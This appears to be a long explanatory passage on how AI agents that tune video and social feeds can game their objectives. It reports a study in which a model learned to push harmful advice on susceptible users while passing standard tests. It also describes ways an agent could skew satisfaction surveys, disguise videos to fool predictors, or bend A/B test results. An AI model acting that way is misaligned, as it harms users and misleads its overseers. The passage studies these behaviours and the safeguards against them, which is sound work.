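Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the details didn't describe anyone as gullible. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model scored the same as before training. When asked to reason before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

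Averages on the video app could hide the same thing. Suppose users watch 50 minutes a day on average, and the agent adds 30 minutes for 2% of them. Average watch time rises by 0.6 minutes, or 1.2%, which is many times the 0.05% gain for which YouTube launched a new reward. If those users used to call 60% of their videos worth their time and now call none of them that, the app-wide figure falls only from 60% to 58.8%. Such susceptible users exist, since self-control problems added far more time for some participants in the digital addiction experiment than for others. A personalised feed that maximises watch time could find the most susceptible users without anyone intending it to.

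Williams and colleagues tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons, so it remains an inference that a real feed would target susceptible people. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on people's ratings taught models to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct. OpenAI's withdrawn update and the experiments in *Moloch's Bargain*, both from 2025, point to the same danger in training for approval, but neither shows models treating susceptible people differently.

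### Influencing the survey

The app's objective relies on surveys, which few people answer. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) analysed satisfaction surveys at Google and found that users answered about 2% of them, and that satisfied users were more likely to answer. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found signs of the same bias in a customer chat service, where people who gave no rating had probably had worse experiences.

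TikTok measures satisfaction as the number of "like" answers divided by all answers, according to Yu and colleagues. That ratio can rise because fewer unhappy people respond. Suppose 600 of 1,000 viewers are glad they watched and 400 aren't, and 3% of the glad viewers answer:

| Share of unhappy viewers who answer | Glad answers | Unhappy answers | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
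| 1% | 18 | 4 | 82% |

True satisfaction is 60% in both rows. An agent could move the app from the first row to the second by starting a gripping video as soon as a disappointing one ends, so that annoyed viewers are already watching it before they notice the question.

Google corrects for uneven response rates with the same kind of weighting that TikTok uses. If the model accurately predicts who will answer, the weighting brings the second row back to 60%. If it still predicts that 2% of unhappy viewers will answer, the corrected figure is 75%. Christakopoulou and colleagues also cap the weights, which keeps a few answers from dominating but leaves some of the bias.

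An A/B test doesn't remove the problem. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, 2019) shows that even when a company assigns users completely at random, the change it is testing can affect who responds. The respondents in the two groups may therefore differ, although the groups started out alike.

An agent could also raise its score by changing when the survey appears. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, according to Li and colleagues. This rule makes sense because people should see a video before they judge it, but it excludes anyone who swipes away in disgust after three seconds. An agent that could edit the rule might ask at the funniest moment of a clip, before viewers have had time to regret watching. Li and colleagues checked their survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. That check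 can't show whether the survey misses people who engage a great deal and later wish they hadn't.

Most videos never get enough survey answers to be judged on those alone, so the agent's score depends largely on a model's predictions, and the agent can try to raise its score by changing that model's inputs. The inputs to Google's model include a video's topic, age and popularity, and TikTok's also include the creator's identity. Meta's model uses the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, so a change that raises predicted likes might also raise predicted satisfaction. If the video app's model predicts that people will value repair videos from a certain channel, the agent could film an argument in a car park with a bicycle in the shot, label it as a repair video and publish it on that channel.

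Companies have observed the response bias in live systems. The published accounts of feed agents at YouTube, Kuaishou and Meta don't describe an agent exploiting this bias or disguising a video to fool a predictor, so both are inferences from how the systems work. New survey answers would eventually expose a disguised video, but at Kuaishou's rates a video with 50,000 views collects about five answers.

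## Limiting what the agent may do for its score

The company behind the video app can close loopholes in the agent's objective as it finds them, but an agent that tries 100 changes a week will probably find some of them first. The company therefore also needs limits that help even when the objective is wrong. It can cap the harm a change may do, limit how hard the agent searches, remove the agent's incentive to change users, or take away some of its powers.

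### Guardrails in deployed agents

YouTube's 1% limit on an unnamed metric is only an instruction, "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%", that Wang and colleagues put in the prompt for the agent that picks candidates for live tests. A company can write or change such an instruction in seconds, but a language model can misjudge or overlook it. A separate program that reads the metric and stops the experiment if it exceeds the limit would be more dependable.

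This kind of limit also needs a fixed starting point. If the agent compares each change with the current feed, 20 launches that each raise the metric by 0.9% will all pass, even though together they raise it by about 20%.

Azhar and colleagues enforce the budget for Meta's agent in code, through the optimiser that corrects the agent's proposals, so no configuration that goes live can exceed it. With a budget of 100, for example, a proposal to give three sources 60, 50 and 20 is 30 over, and the optimiser changes it to the closest set of shares within the budget, which is 50, 40 and 10.

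Meta can make this guarantee because it can calculate how much computing a configuration will use before running it, but nobody has a formula for the regret or lost sleep a configuration will cause. The method therefore protects the company's computing budget and does not directly help users. The video app could limit predicted regret instead of computing use, but the guarantee would then apply only to the prediction.

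Kuaishou has the most detailed rules of the three, and it deliberately made them lenient. According to *AgentX*, each line of business, such as live streaming or advertising, has its own guardrail metrics and limits, and all of them share a few measures of stability. A composite score weighs several business objectives against each other, so a fall in one metric alone doesn't block a change. Crossing most thresholds prompts a review. Severe deterioration still blocks a change, but a change that does moderate harm can go through an exception process if its gain is large enough.

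The case for this design is that strict vetoes produce many false alarms. Suppose a company checks 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A harmless change would set off at least one of them 64% of the time, so a company that rejected every change that set off an alarm would discard most of its good changes. Some worthwhile changes also make a metric worse for a while. Watch time fell temporarily when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

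Exception reviews can let a gain for the business offset a harm to users. A large rise in watch time counts in favour of the change, but when the agent is capturing attention, that rise may be a sign of the harm. Kuaishou could reduce false alarms without this trade-off by requiring stronger evidence before each veto. Separate limits for each business also leave gaps, because an advertising change that makes the main feed worse might go unnoticed unless one of the few shared metrics shows the effect.

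### Weights and constraints

A composite score is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum puts a price on harm. Suppose the video app measures regret as the percentage of users who say the next morning that they wish they had watched less, and scores each change as follows:

score = extra minutes per day − 2 × extra percentage points of regret

| Change | Extra minutes | Extra regret | Score | Within a limit of 0.5 points? |
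|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer repair lessons | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| More car-park arguments | 6 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Arguments that never pause | 12 | 3 | 6 | No |

The agent picks the arguments that never pause. If the company doubles the weight on regret to 4, the scores become 0.2, −2 and 0, and the agent picks the lessons instead. But a new change that adds 20 minutes and 3 points of regret would then score 8. At any weight, a large enough gain in minutes can outweigh the added regret. A constraint that limits added regret to 0.5 points rules out all the arguments, however many minutes they add.

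If the company puts a weight on regret, it decides how much regret lowers the agent's score, but the agent will still cause regret whenever doing so raises its total score. A constraint lets the company set the allowed amount of regret directly. Kuaishou's ad generator, which uses minimum standards and adjustable penalties, is closer to a constraint.

As with the ad generator's quality minimum, though, the agent gains nothing by doing better than a constraint requires. The company can combine a weight and a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score for all regret and rejecting any change that raises regret by more than 0.5 points. It still has to choose the weight and the limit, and neither helps with harms that nobody measures.

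### Making the agent search less hard

Some methods offer partial protection against unmeasured harms by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people already find tolerable. The simplest is a penalty for departing from a baseline, such as today's feed:

objective = score − β × distance from the baseline

The distance measures how much the agent has changed the mix of videos that users see, and β sets the weight of the penalty for changing it. The penalty discourages extremes, such as videos far more intense than any the app has shown before, but it also preserves any faults in the baseline.

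A penalty for changing the overall mix of videos can also fail if a few scores are enormous. Suppose the agent raises the chance of showing one overrated video from one in a million to one in a thousand. The mix barely changes, so the penalty is tiny. But if that video's score is a million times the average, as a few scores were at Facebook, the agent's average score rises about a thousandfold. Kwa and colleagues prove that this problem is general when errors have heavy tails, so a company that relies on this penalty should also cap its scores.

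Early stopping means the company stops the agent near the point where optimisation no longer helps and starts to do damage. The company can find that point only with a measure the agent isn't optimising, such as a panel's next-morning answers that never enter the agent's score. A feed agent's work has no natural end, so in practice the company would periodically freeze the feed and wait for the panel's answers.

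Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best one. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how it works. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as the changes a human engineer might make, weighted by how likely each is. The agent sorts these by expected score and draws one at random from, say, the top 10%.

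Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely changes, and the one with the highest score works by severe attention capture. An agent that maximises will certainly choose it. An agent that quantilises over the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, and a purely random choice has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the agent draws from the top fraction q, no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so:

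expected harm ≤ expected harm under the base distribution ÷ q

If the agent picks at random from the top 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple taken is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the heap.

Quantilisation achieves the highest expected score of any method with the same guarantee. The LessWrong forum post *when to use quantilization* gives two conditions for this to be useful. The score must leave out something important, and the designer must know that ordinary actions do acceptably well on what it leaves out. Imitating ordinary actions is then safe but gains little, while maximising the score comes with no guarantee.

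Feeds fit these assumptions poorly. If engineers have spent years trying to raise watch time, perhaps 5% of their ideas capture attention. If all of those ideas score in the top 10%, an agent that picks at random from that group will choose one half the time. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and a feed agent chooses repeatedly. If each launch carries an independent 1% risk, the risk over 100 launches is 63%.

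*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that weaker optimisation is worthwhile, because it holds back good plans as well as bad ones. This objection is strong for an agent working on a hard scientific problem but weaker for the video app, which might lose a few hundredths of a percent of its watch time, some of which users would rather not have spent.

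### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent can also allow for the possibility that its instructions are wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the stated objective as evidence about what the designer really wants. The agent considers many possible true objectives and estimates how probable each one is:

P(true | stated) ∝ P(stated | true) × P(true)

The middle term is the probability that a designer with a given true objective would have written the stated one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method estimates this probability by assuming designers tend to pick objectives that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The stated objective is therefore strong evidence of what the designer wants in familiar situations, but weak evidence of what they want in new ones.

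Suppose the company wrote "raise watch time" when its app had only ordinary videos made by people, and in tests the instruction produced a feed that users liked. The company might want minutes for their own sake, or only minutes that users are glad of. Both would explain the instruction equally well. They come apart once the agent can generate its own videos:

| Option | Value if the company wants all minutes | Value if it wants only welcome minutes | Average | Worst case |
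|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better repair lesson | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A generated car-park argument | 12 | −5 | 3.5 | −5 |

An agent that judges its options by their average outcome makes the argument, while a risk-averse agent judges them by their worst case and makes the lesson. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this worst-case rule and an alternative that compares each outcome with a reference point.

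The method protects against situations the designer didn't foresee, but much less against a fault that was already there. If watch time was capturing attention on the original app and nobody noticed, the agent will treat that behaviour as what the company wanted. The designer also has to supply the list of possible objectives. If the list is too short, the agent may never consider the right one, and if it is too long, almost every action will look terrible under some objective, so the agent will do very little.

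### Removing the incentive to change users

A recommendation can raise an agent's score by pleasing the user now, or by changing the user's tastes so that later recommendations do better. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose giving the agent credit only for the first effect. They call tastes "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what a user's tastes should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them.

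Let U be the score, a the agent's action and Z the user's tastes. The two ways to score an action are:

ordinary score = U(a, Z as a would change it)

path-specific score = U(a, Z as it would be under a default action)

In the earlier example, a left-wing user clicks on 10% of right-wing posts, and seeing eight of them first raises the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 60%. If the default is that tastes stay as they are, the scores for a session of 30 posts are:

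| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing posts | 12 | 12 |
| 8 right-wing posts, then 22 left-wing | 14 | 9.6 |

Under the path-specific objective, provoking the user no longer raises the agent's score. The agent can still respond if the user's tastes change for some other reason. Instead of freezing tastes, the designer can use a rule for how they normally develop, or simulate how they would develop under a recommender that the designer trusts.

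Farquhar and colleagues tested all three defaults in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed. Each slowed the change in users' tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. None stopped the change, because even random recommendations change tastes somewhat in this simulation.

Removing the incentive therefore makes users safe only if the agent's side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to side effects, since most people are influenced in many directions. But in the experiment on X, the ranked feed shifted some users' political views within seven weeks, which gives some reason to doubt this.

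The path-specific score is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure it without further assumptions, because it depends on what the same user would have done with different tastes. The company needs a simulation, a diagram of what causes what, and a way to observe tastes. It also has to make a moral judgment about which tastes are delicate. It might count political views as delicate, but not an interest in bicycles.

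A penalty on preference shift addresses side effects as well as deliberate influence. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender lost points for moving users away from "safe" shifts. These were defined by users' original tastes and their tastes under a random feed, the same baselines used to measure the damage. Penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to these safe shifts. However, the method needs a model of how tastes produce choices, and because nobody can observe true tastes, researchers can only check whether the model predicts behaviour. A large enough gain in engagement can also outweigh the penalty, so the recommender may still shift users' tastes.

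### Which preferences should count

These methods all need a standard for judging how well an agent serves a user whose preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight standards and finds that each either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up these scores gets a positive total from the third exposure on.

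| Standard for judging the feed | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Can reward making the user easier to please |
| Final preferences | Ignores any objections the user had at the start |
| Initial preferences | Can hold users to views they would otherwise outgrow |
| Preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
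| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The immediate reaction alone | Can reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the user could come to have | Can leave doing nothing as the only option |

Under the last standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, the system may influence a user only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the user might end up with. A feed that taught Bob to mend his bicycle might pass. But in their example, Bob originally wants no conspiracy theories and would want nothing else once converted, so the system has to do nothing.

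The video app's next-morning survey resembles the second standard on a small scale, because people's answers would improve if the feed gradually made them content to spend every evening on car-park arguments.

One reply to this argument is that the examples are very simple, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would fail on a real app. Carroll and colleagues accept this. They also point out that their mathematics can't directly represent preferences about influence itself, such as a wish to acquire a taste for classical music. If users could state such wishes, the system would have a better basis for telling welcome from unwelcome influence. Several of the standards also compare the system with inaction, and it isn't clear what inaction means for a feed. It could mean a chronological feed, a random one or no app at all, and the result would be different for each.

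The system may not need an optimal rule. People do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change, without any theory of which wishes count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could do something similar. The company would then decide case by case which influence is acceptable. For example, it might let the agent develop a user's interest in cooking but forbid it to count a change in the user's political views as a success.

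### Taking powers away

Some limits don't require the company to measure welfare or predict how tastes will change. The most basic is to stop the agent from editing the measure the company uses to judge it. YouTube's agent can rewrite the ranking model's reward, but engineers choose the north-star metrics used to judge whether the new reward was an improvement. On the video app, the agent should also have no control over the survey's wording or timing, the model that predicts survey answers, or the logs.

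The deployed agents already work within such restrictions. Meta requires its agent to choose each adjustment from a fixed set and instructs it in the prompt not to invent others. Kuaishou keeps a whitelist of settings that its agents may change, and any feature they write must stay off until someone enables it. According to figures in *AgentX*, about 20 of the 268 ideas that AgentX's review rejected broke the whitelist, another hard constraint or the limits on what the agent can do. These restrictions mostly protect the production system, but a company could use the same mechanism to prevent agents from changing autoplay or late-night notification settings.

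Caps on session length or autoplay limit harm even when the agent's objective is badly wrong. If autoplay stops after fifteen minutes, a user who planned to watch for that long has to decide whether to continue before seeing another video. The agent may respond by making the first fifteen minutes more gripping or by bringing the user back more often, so the company may also need to cap notifications and total daily autoplay. Caps also annoy people who are halfway through a film or a repair course. Letting users set or extend their own limits reduces this annoyance.

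Human approval is useful for changes that are too varied to cover with a fixed rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a way to combine it with a short planning horizon. Training leaves out outcomes beyond the horizon, and an overseer's approval guides the agent on longer-term effects instead. The agent then has little reason to begin a long scheme whose steps the overseer wouldn't approve. The paper cites experiments in which this combination prevented language-model agents from exploiting their rewards over several steps. The method works only as far as the overseer can foresee the consequences, which is difficult when a change alters people's habits over months.

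Reviewers can't study 100 changes a week closely, so the company has to choose which ones they see. For the video app, it might divide the agent's powers like this:

| Kind of change | Permission |
|---|---|
| Candidate shares and ranking weights, within set ranges | The agent may act alone |
| New ranking formulas, new data about users, different treatment for one group, new types of generated video | A person must approve |
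| The agent's own score, the survey, the logs, the guardrails and the caps | The agent may suggest changes but can't make them |

For the changes in the middle row, a reviewer should see the predicted metrics and examples of the feeds that heavy users and new users would get, because a formula that looks harmless can still fill one person's feed with car-park arguments.

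## Testing a change and watching for harm

Suppose the video app's agent has tested a new ranking formula for two weeks. Watch time is up, and the agent asks a reviewer for permission to keep the change. The reviewer has to work out whether the gain is real and likely to last, and whether users are better off.

### What a two-week test can miss

Two weeks is an ordinary length for an A/B test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 26 experts, who said tests typically last from three days to three months. Most of the experts trust short tests to show whether an effect is positive or negative. At Netflix, for example, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

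The exceptions tend to involve content quality, which a feed agent changes constantly. One was YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. In another, Facebook began sending users only its more relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.

Even when a test result has the right direction, its size can be badly wrong. People try new things because they are new, so some effects shrink. In a test at Pinterest, badges raised daily users by 7% early on but by only 2.5% later. Other effects grow as habits form. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half of its final effect on daily users. If the effect follows a smooth exponential curve, a two-week test will measure on average only about 15% of the final effect. A change that will eventually reduce the app's daily users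 by 0.2% would then look like a drop of 0.03%, which most tests couldn't detect.

Users who leave can distort average watch time as well as average survey scores. Suppose 1,000 people watch 50 minutes a day each. A change drives 30 of them away, and the other 970 now watch 51 minutes. Watch time per active user has risen by 2%, but total watch time has fallen by about 1%. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato and Li, 2026) warns that a change can look beneficial in the short term and neutral in the long term and still lower total value. The app should divide total watch time by everyone it assigned to the group, counting those who left as zero. It can't count missing survey answers as zero, so it would have to contact the people who left and ask them why.

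Short tests also over-represent heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, and two-thirds of them are heavy users. If a change raised heavy users' satisfaction by 2 points and lowered light users' by 2.5, average satisfaction across all 200 people would fall by 0.25 points, but the test would show a gain of 0.5. Doubling the length of a test usually only halves this bias.

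An ordinary A/B test assumes that the groups don't affect each other. If people in the test group send car-park arguments to friends in the comparison group, both groups see more arguments and the measured difference shrinks. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) studies how such spillovers change a platform's chances of finding a false effect or missing a real one. The company can reduce spillovers by giving whole towns or circles of friends the same version, but it then has far fewer independent units to compare, so it needs a bigger test.

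### How Google measured ad blindness

Google changed an objective after measuring one of these slow effects. A short test of its search page might suggest that more ads bring in more money, but people who see poor ads may gradually stop clicking on ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) tests for this effect, which it calls ads blindness.

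Running the A/B test for longer wasn't enough to measure the slow effect, because the immediate effect of a change in ads drifts with the seasons and other system updates, and this drift can be larger than the slow effect. So when the test ended, the researchers showed both groups the same ads. Any difference in clicking during this "post-period" had to come from what people had learned earlier.

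A post-period gives no answer until the test is over. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers also drew a fresh group each day from people who normally saw the old ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. Then:

learned effect = click rate after weeks of the new ads − click rate of the fresh group

Both groups see the same ads on the day they are compared, so the immediate effect cancels out. If the fresh group clicked on 3% of ads and the long-exposed group on 2.7%, people would have learned to click 10% less.

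Willingness to click rose or fell with the quality of the ads people had seen, then levelled off. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), a paper on the same work, measures quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to. The team used these results to write a new objective that predicts long-run effects from short-run measures. In 2011 Google changed its ad ranking to place more emphasis on users' satisfaction after they click. It also roughly halved the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

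The case shows that measuring slow effects can change a company's decisions, but Google had a reason to act because ad blindness costs it money. A late-night viewing habit would earn the video app money. The same method would reveal the habit, but the company would fix it only if its objective included users' welfare.

To look for such a habit, the app could test a change for eight weeks and then give both groups the old feed for two weeks. If the test group still watched more after midnight than the control group, the change had probably altered their habits. The main drawback is that these tests are slow. Google's studies usually took about three months each, so the team had very few data points for building its predictive model.

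An agent could also make a predictive model of this kind unreliable. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop imagined a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity will rise without the increase in day-60 activity it used to predict.

### When useless changes look like gains

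Suppose the app's agent tests 100 changes in a week and none of them has any effect. At the usual two-sided 5% level, about five will show a significant result by chance, and about 2.5 of those will look like gains. At that rate, about 130 changes with no effect would look like gains over a year.

Now suppose ten of the 100 changes really do raise watch time, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. On average, the agent will find eight real gains and about 2.25 false ones, so roughly 22% of its winners will be false. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) cites a range of 18% to 25% from an analysis of nearly 5,000 effects measured on a commercial testing platform, where about 70% of the effects were truly zero. If the real gains are so small that a test detects only 20% of them, false winners will outnumber real ones.

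Checking several metrics adds to the problem. If a change has no real effects, testing eight independent metrics at the 5% threshold gives a 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of metrics. Schultzberg argues that only success metrics should be counted. A change has to pass every guardrail to launch, so adding guardrails can't raise the chance of launching a change that has no effect.

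That argument deals with useless changes, not harmful ones. Suppose the video app launches a change that really raises watch time, but a welfare guardrail fails to detect the harm it does. Schultzberg regards that launch as correct because the change moved a success metric. For the app, it would be the mistake the guardrail was meant to prevent. The app should therefore require a test to show that a change stays within each limit, because a result of "no significant harm" may only mean that the test was too small.

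Agents also make it easy to keep searching the data until a favorable result appears. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) notes that checking results every day, or choosing the metric after seeing them, severely inflates the number of false launches. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a team describes a case where someone asked an agent to investigate whether there were valid reasons to remove a particular date from the data. The team now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and tests extended after someone saw the results.

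A change that wrongly appears to be an improvement can also damage later tests. Zhang and colleagues describe a "KEEP ratchet", in which an agent accepts such a change, makes it the new baseline and builds its next changes on it.

The simplest remedy is to retest each winner on new users, with the metric, length and threshold fixed beforehand. In the example, the number of false winners would fall from 2.25 a week to about 0.06, or about three a year. This requires ten more tests a week, and between one and two of the eight real gains would fail the second test by chance.

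A confirmation test also gives a more accurate estimate of a change's effect, because winning changes tend to be those that random noise helped. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), from Netflix, gets a similar benefit by splitting each experiment's data, using one part to choose the winner and the other to measure its effect.

Repeating everything is expensive, so a company might instead shrink its estimates:

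adjusted gain = measured gain × V ÷ (V + noise variance)

Here V is how much true effects usually vary. If true effects and noise both have a standard deviation of 0.03%, the company should treat a measured gain of 0.06% as 0.03%. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a version that shrinks very large effects less. In 167 experiments that Meta had run twice, this version cut the average gap between the first estimate and the second result by 21%. Shrinkage corrects for luck but doesn't show whether users welcomed the extra minutes.

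Simulating users isn't yet a good way to reduce the live traffic a test needs. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) compared a general-purpose model's predictions with the results of 67 real marketing tests. The model got the direction right about 70% of the time, not clearly better than simple guesses, and it greatly exaggerated the size of effects until the researchers calibrated it.

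### Small harms that add up

Fifty launches that each lower welfare by 0.02% add up to a loss of about 1%. If the app's tests can reliably detect only a loss of 0.05% or more, all fifty are likely to pass.

Bigger tests are an expensive answer. Schultzberg gives the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is how much users differ, δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8 for a 5% test with an 80% chance of success. If σ is as large as the average itself, then:

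| Loss to detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 392 million |
| 0.05% | 63 million |
| 1% | 157,000 |

No small app can detect these harms individually, but many could detect the combined effect of all fifty by using a holdout. The company keeps 157,000 randomly chosen users on the old feed for six months and compares them with a similar group that has received every change. If the second group is 1% worse off, the company will probably find out.

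If a six-month holdout shows that changes to the feed have lowered users' welfare, the company won't know which changes were responsible. It would have to switch off half of them for some users, see whether welfare recovers, and repeat the process within the half that caused the harm. Users in the holdout also miss six months of improvements, and engineers have to keep an old version of the feed running. The holdout is never perfectly separate from the other users, because creators adapt to the new feed and both groups see their videos.

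Keeping a running total of the estimated effects takes far fewer resources. A test that can just detect a 0.05% change has a standard error of about 0.018%, so a single estimated loss of 0.02% can't be distinguished from zero. Fifty such estimates add up to a loss of 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.75% to 1.25%. If the company recorded each result only as "not significant", nobody would see this loss, even though the company already had the data to detect it.

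The company should record the estimated effect on welfare of every change it launches, statistically significant or not, and stop launching when the total loss passes a set limit, such as 0.5%. The estimates should come from confirmation tests, because if the agent tries several versions of a change and keeps the one whose welfare figure happened to look best, the total will be too favorable. Adding up short tests also misses slow harms, so the company still needs the holdout.

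### Asking people how they feel about it

All of these calculations assume that the company can measure welfare. Surveys inside the feed are a weak basis for a launch decision because so few people answer. Suppose 60% of those who answer say they are glad they watched. If only 2% of users answer, the true share of users who are glad could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. If 80% of a paid random panel answers, the share must be between 48% and 68%. Weighting the survey answers can narrow the first range, but the panel's result depends much less on the weights being right.

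The company should draw the panel at random from both groups in the test and check that the two groups respond at similar rates before comparing their answers. It should ask about each day's viewing the next morning. The feed may change what people want, so the company could also ask panel members before the test how much they would like to watch, and compare their later viewing with that answer.

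The app could also give each panel member two weeks of the old feed and two weeks of the new one, in random order and without saying which is which, and then ask which they want to keep. It should ask both in the morning and late at night, since people might answer differently. If most choose the new feed at midnight and the old one at breakfast, the new feed probably relies on temptation. The test would still miss harms that take more than four weeks to appear or that people don't notice.

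Panels are also too small to find tiny effects. The company would need about 105,000 answers in each group to detect a fall in the share of glad answers from 60% to 59.4%. It would do better to reserve panels for large changes, suspicious ones and the holdout.

### Trials and audits by outsiders

Without the platform's help, researchers can test other ways of ranking a feed by using a browser extension like the one that moved hostile posts down X's feed in 2024. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such experiments.

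The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used this method too. Stray and colleagues sent everyone's posts, including those of the 2,729 people in the control group, through the same server and returned them all after half a second so that a slower feed couldn't explain the results. They also recorded at least two weeks of ordinary use before changing anything. They then surveyed people before the US election and again before the inauguration, and put one extra question in their feeds each week.

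When their results were combined, the five rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties and slightly worsened user experiences, but a reviewer would also want to see how the rankings differed. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened reported experiences by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced polarisation by almost as much, 0.042, without significantly worsening experiences. None of the rankings, including the one that added news, detectably changed what people knew about the news.

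The effect on polarisation is plausible but not certain. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if there were no real effects, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. But two similar experiments found effects of roughly the same size. Many participants also dropped out, though at similar rates across the groups. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. The trial changed only desktop feeds, and it couldn't show how creators would respond if a whole platform adopted one of these rankings.

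Outsiders can also audit a feed with accounts that they control. Older audits used simple scripts, which behave less like people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, instead let a language model, GPT-4o, run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the 2024 election. They wrote 14 characters, each with an age, a home town and political views, and gave each character 80 accounts. The model read every post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account used both the ranked feed and the chronological one, so the researchers could calculate:

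amplification = (share of posts in ranked feed ÷ share in chronological feed) − 1

Toxic posts were 39% more common in the ranked feed, making up about 5.4% of posts instead of 3.9%. Posts that set groups against each other were 32% more common. The increase in toxic posts was again uneven, at 80% for left-leaning characters with no significant increase for right-leaning ones.

Because accounts of the same character follow the same rules, the method can also test how a platform responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location. The researchers changed one of these on some accounts and kept the character's instructions the same. They found no consistent average effect, but 26 of 252 comparisons for individual characters were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance.

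The method has limits. The accounts were new, the period was unusual, and the researchers told the model to do something active at least once every five posts. The ranked feed also draws on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the ranking formula. GPT-4o may also react to posts differently from the people it imitates, and its reactions influence what the feed shows next. Above all, this kind of audit measures what a feed shows, not how it affects people. It can show that the video app serves more car-park arguments after midnight, but not whether viewers are tired the next day.

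Morosini and colleagues suggest that platforms could run such accounts on a private copy of the feed before a launch. For the video app, this would be an easy way to see what a new formula shows to many kinds of user.

### One launch review

Suppose the agent's new formula gives more weight to how long a session is likely to continue. The app has tested it for two weeks with two million users in each group, and the reviewer set the limits in advance:

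| Measure | Change | 95% interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch time per assigned user | +0.8% | +0.6% to +1.0% | Must rise |
| "Worth my time" answers | 0.0 points | −0.9 to +0.9 | Must not fall by more than 0.5 points |
| Viewing from midnight to 5 a.m. | +3.1% | +2.2% to +4.0% | Must not rise by more than 1% |
| "Not interested" taps per 1,000 videos | +1.6% | +0.5% to +2.7% | Must not rise by more than 1% |

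The rise in watch time is almost certainly real. It is about eight standard errors from zero, so even an agent that runs 100 tests a week would almost never get such a result by chance.

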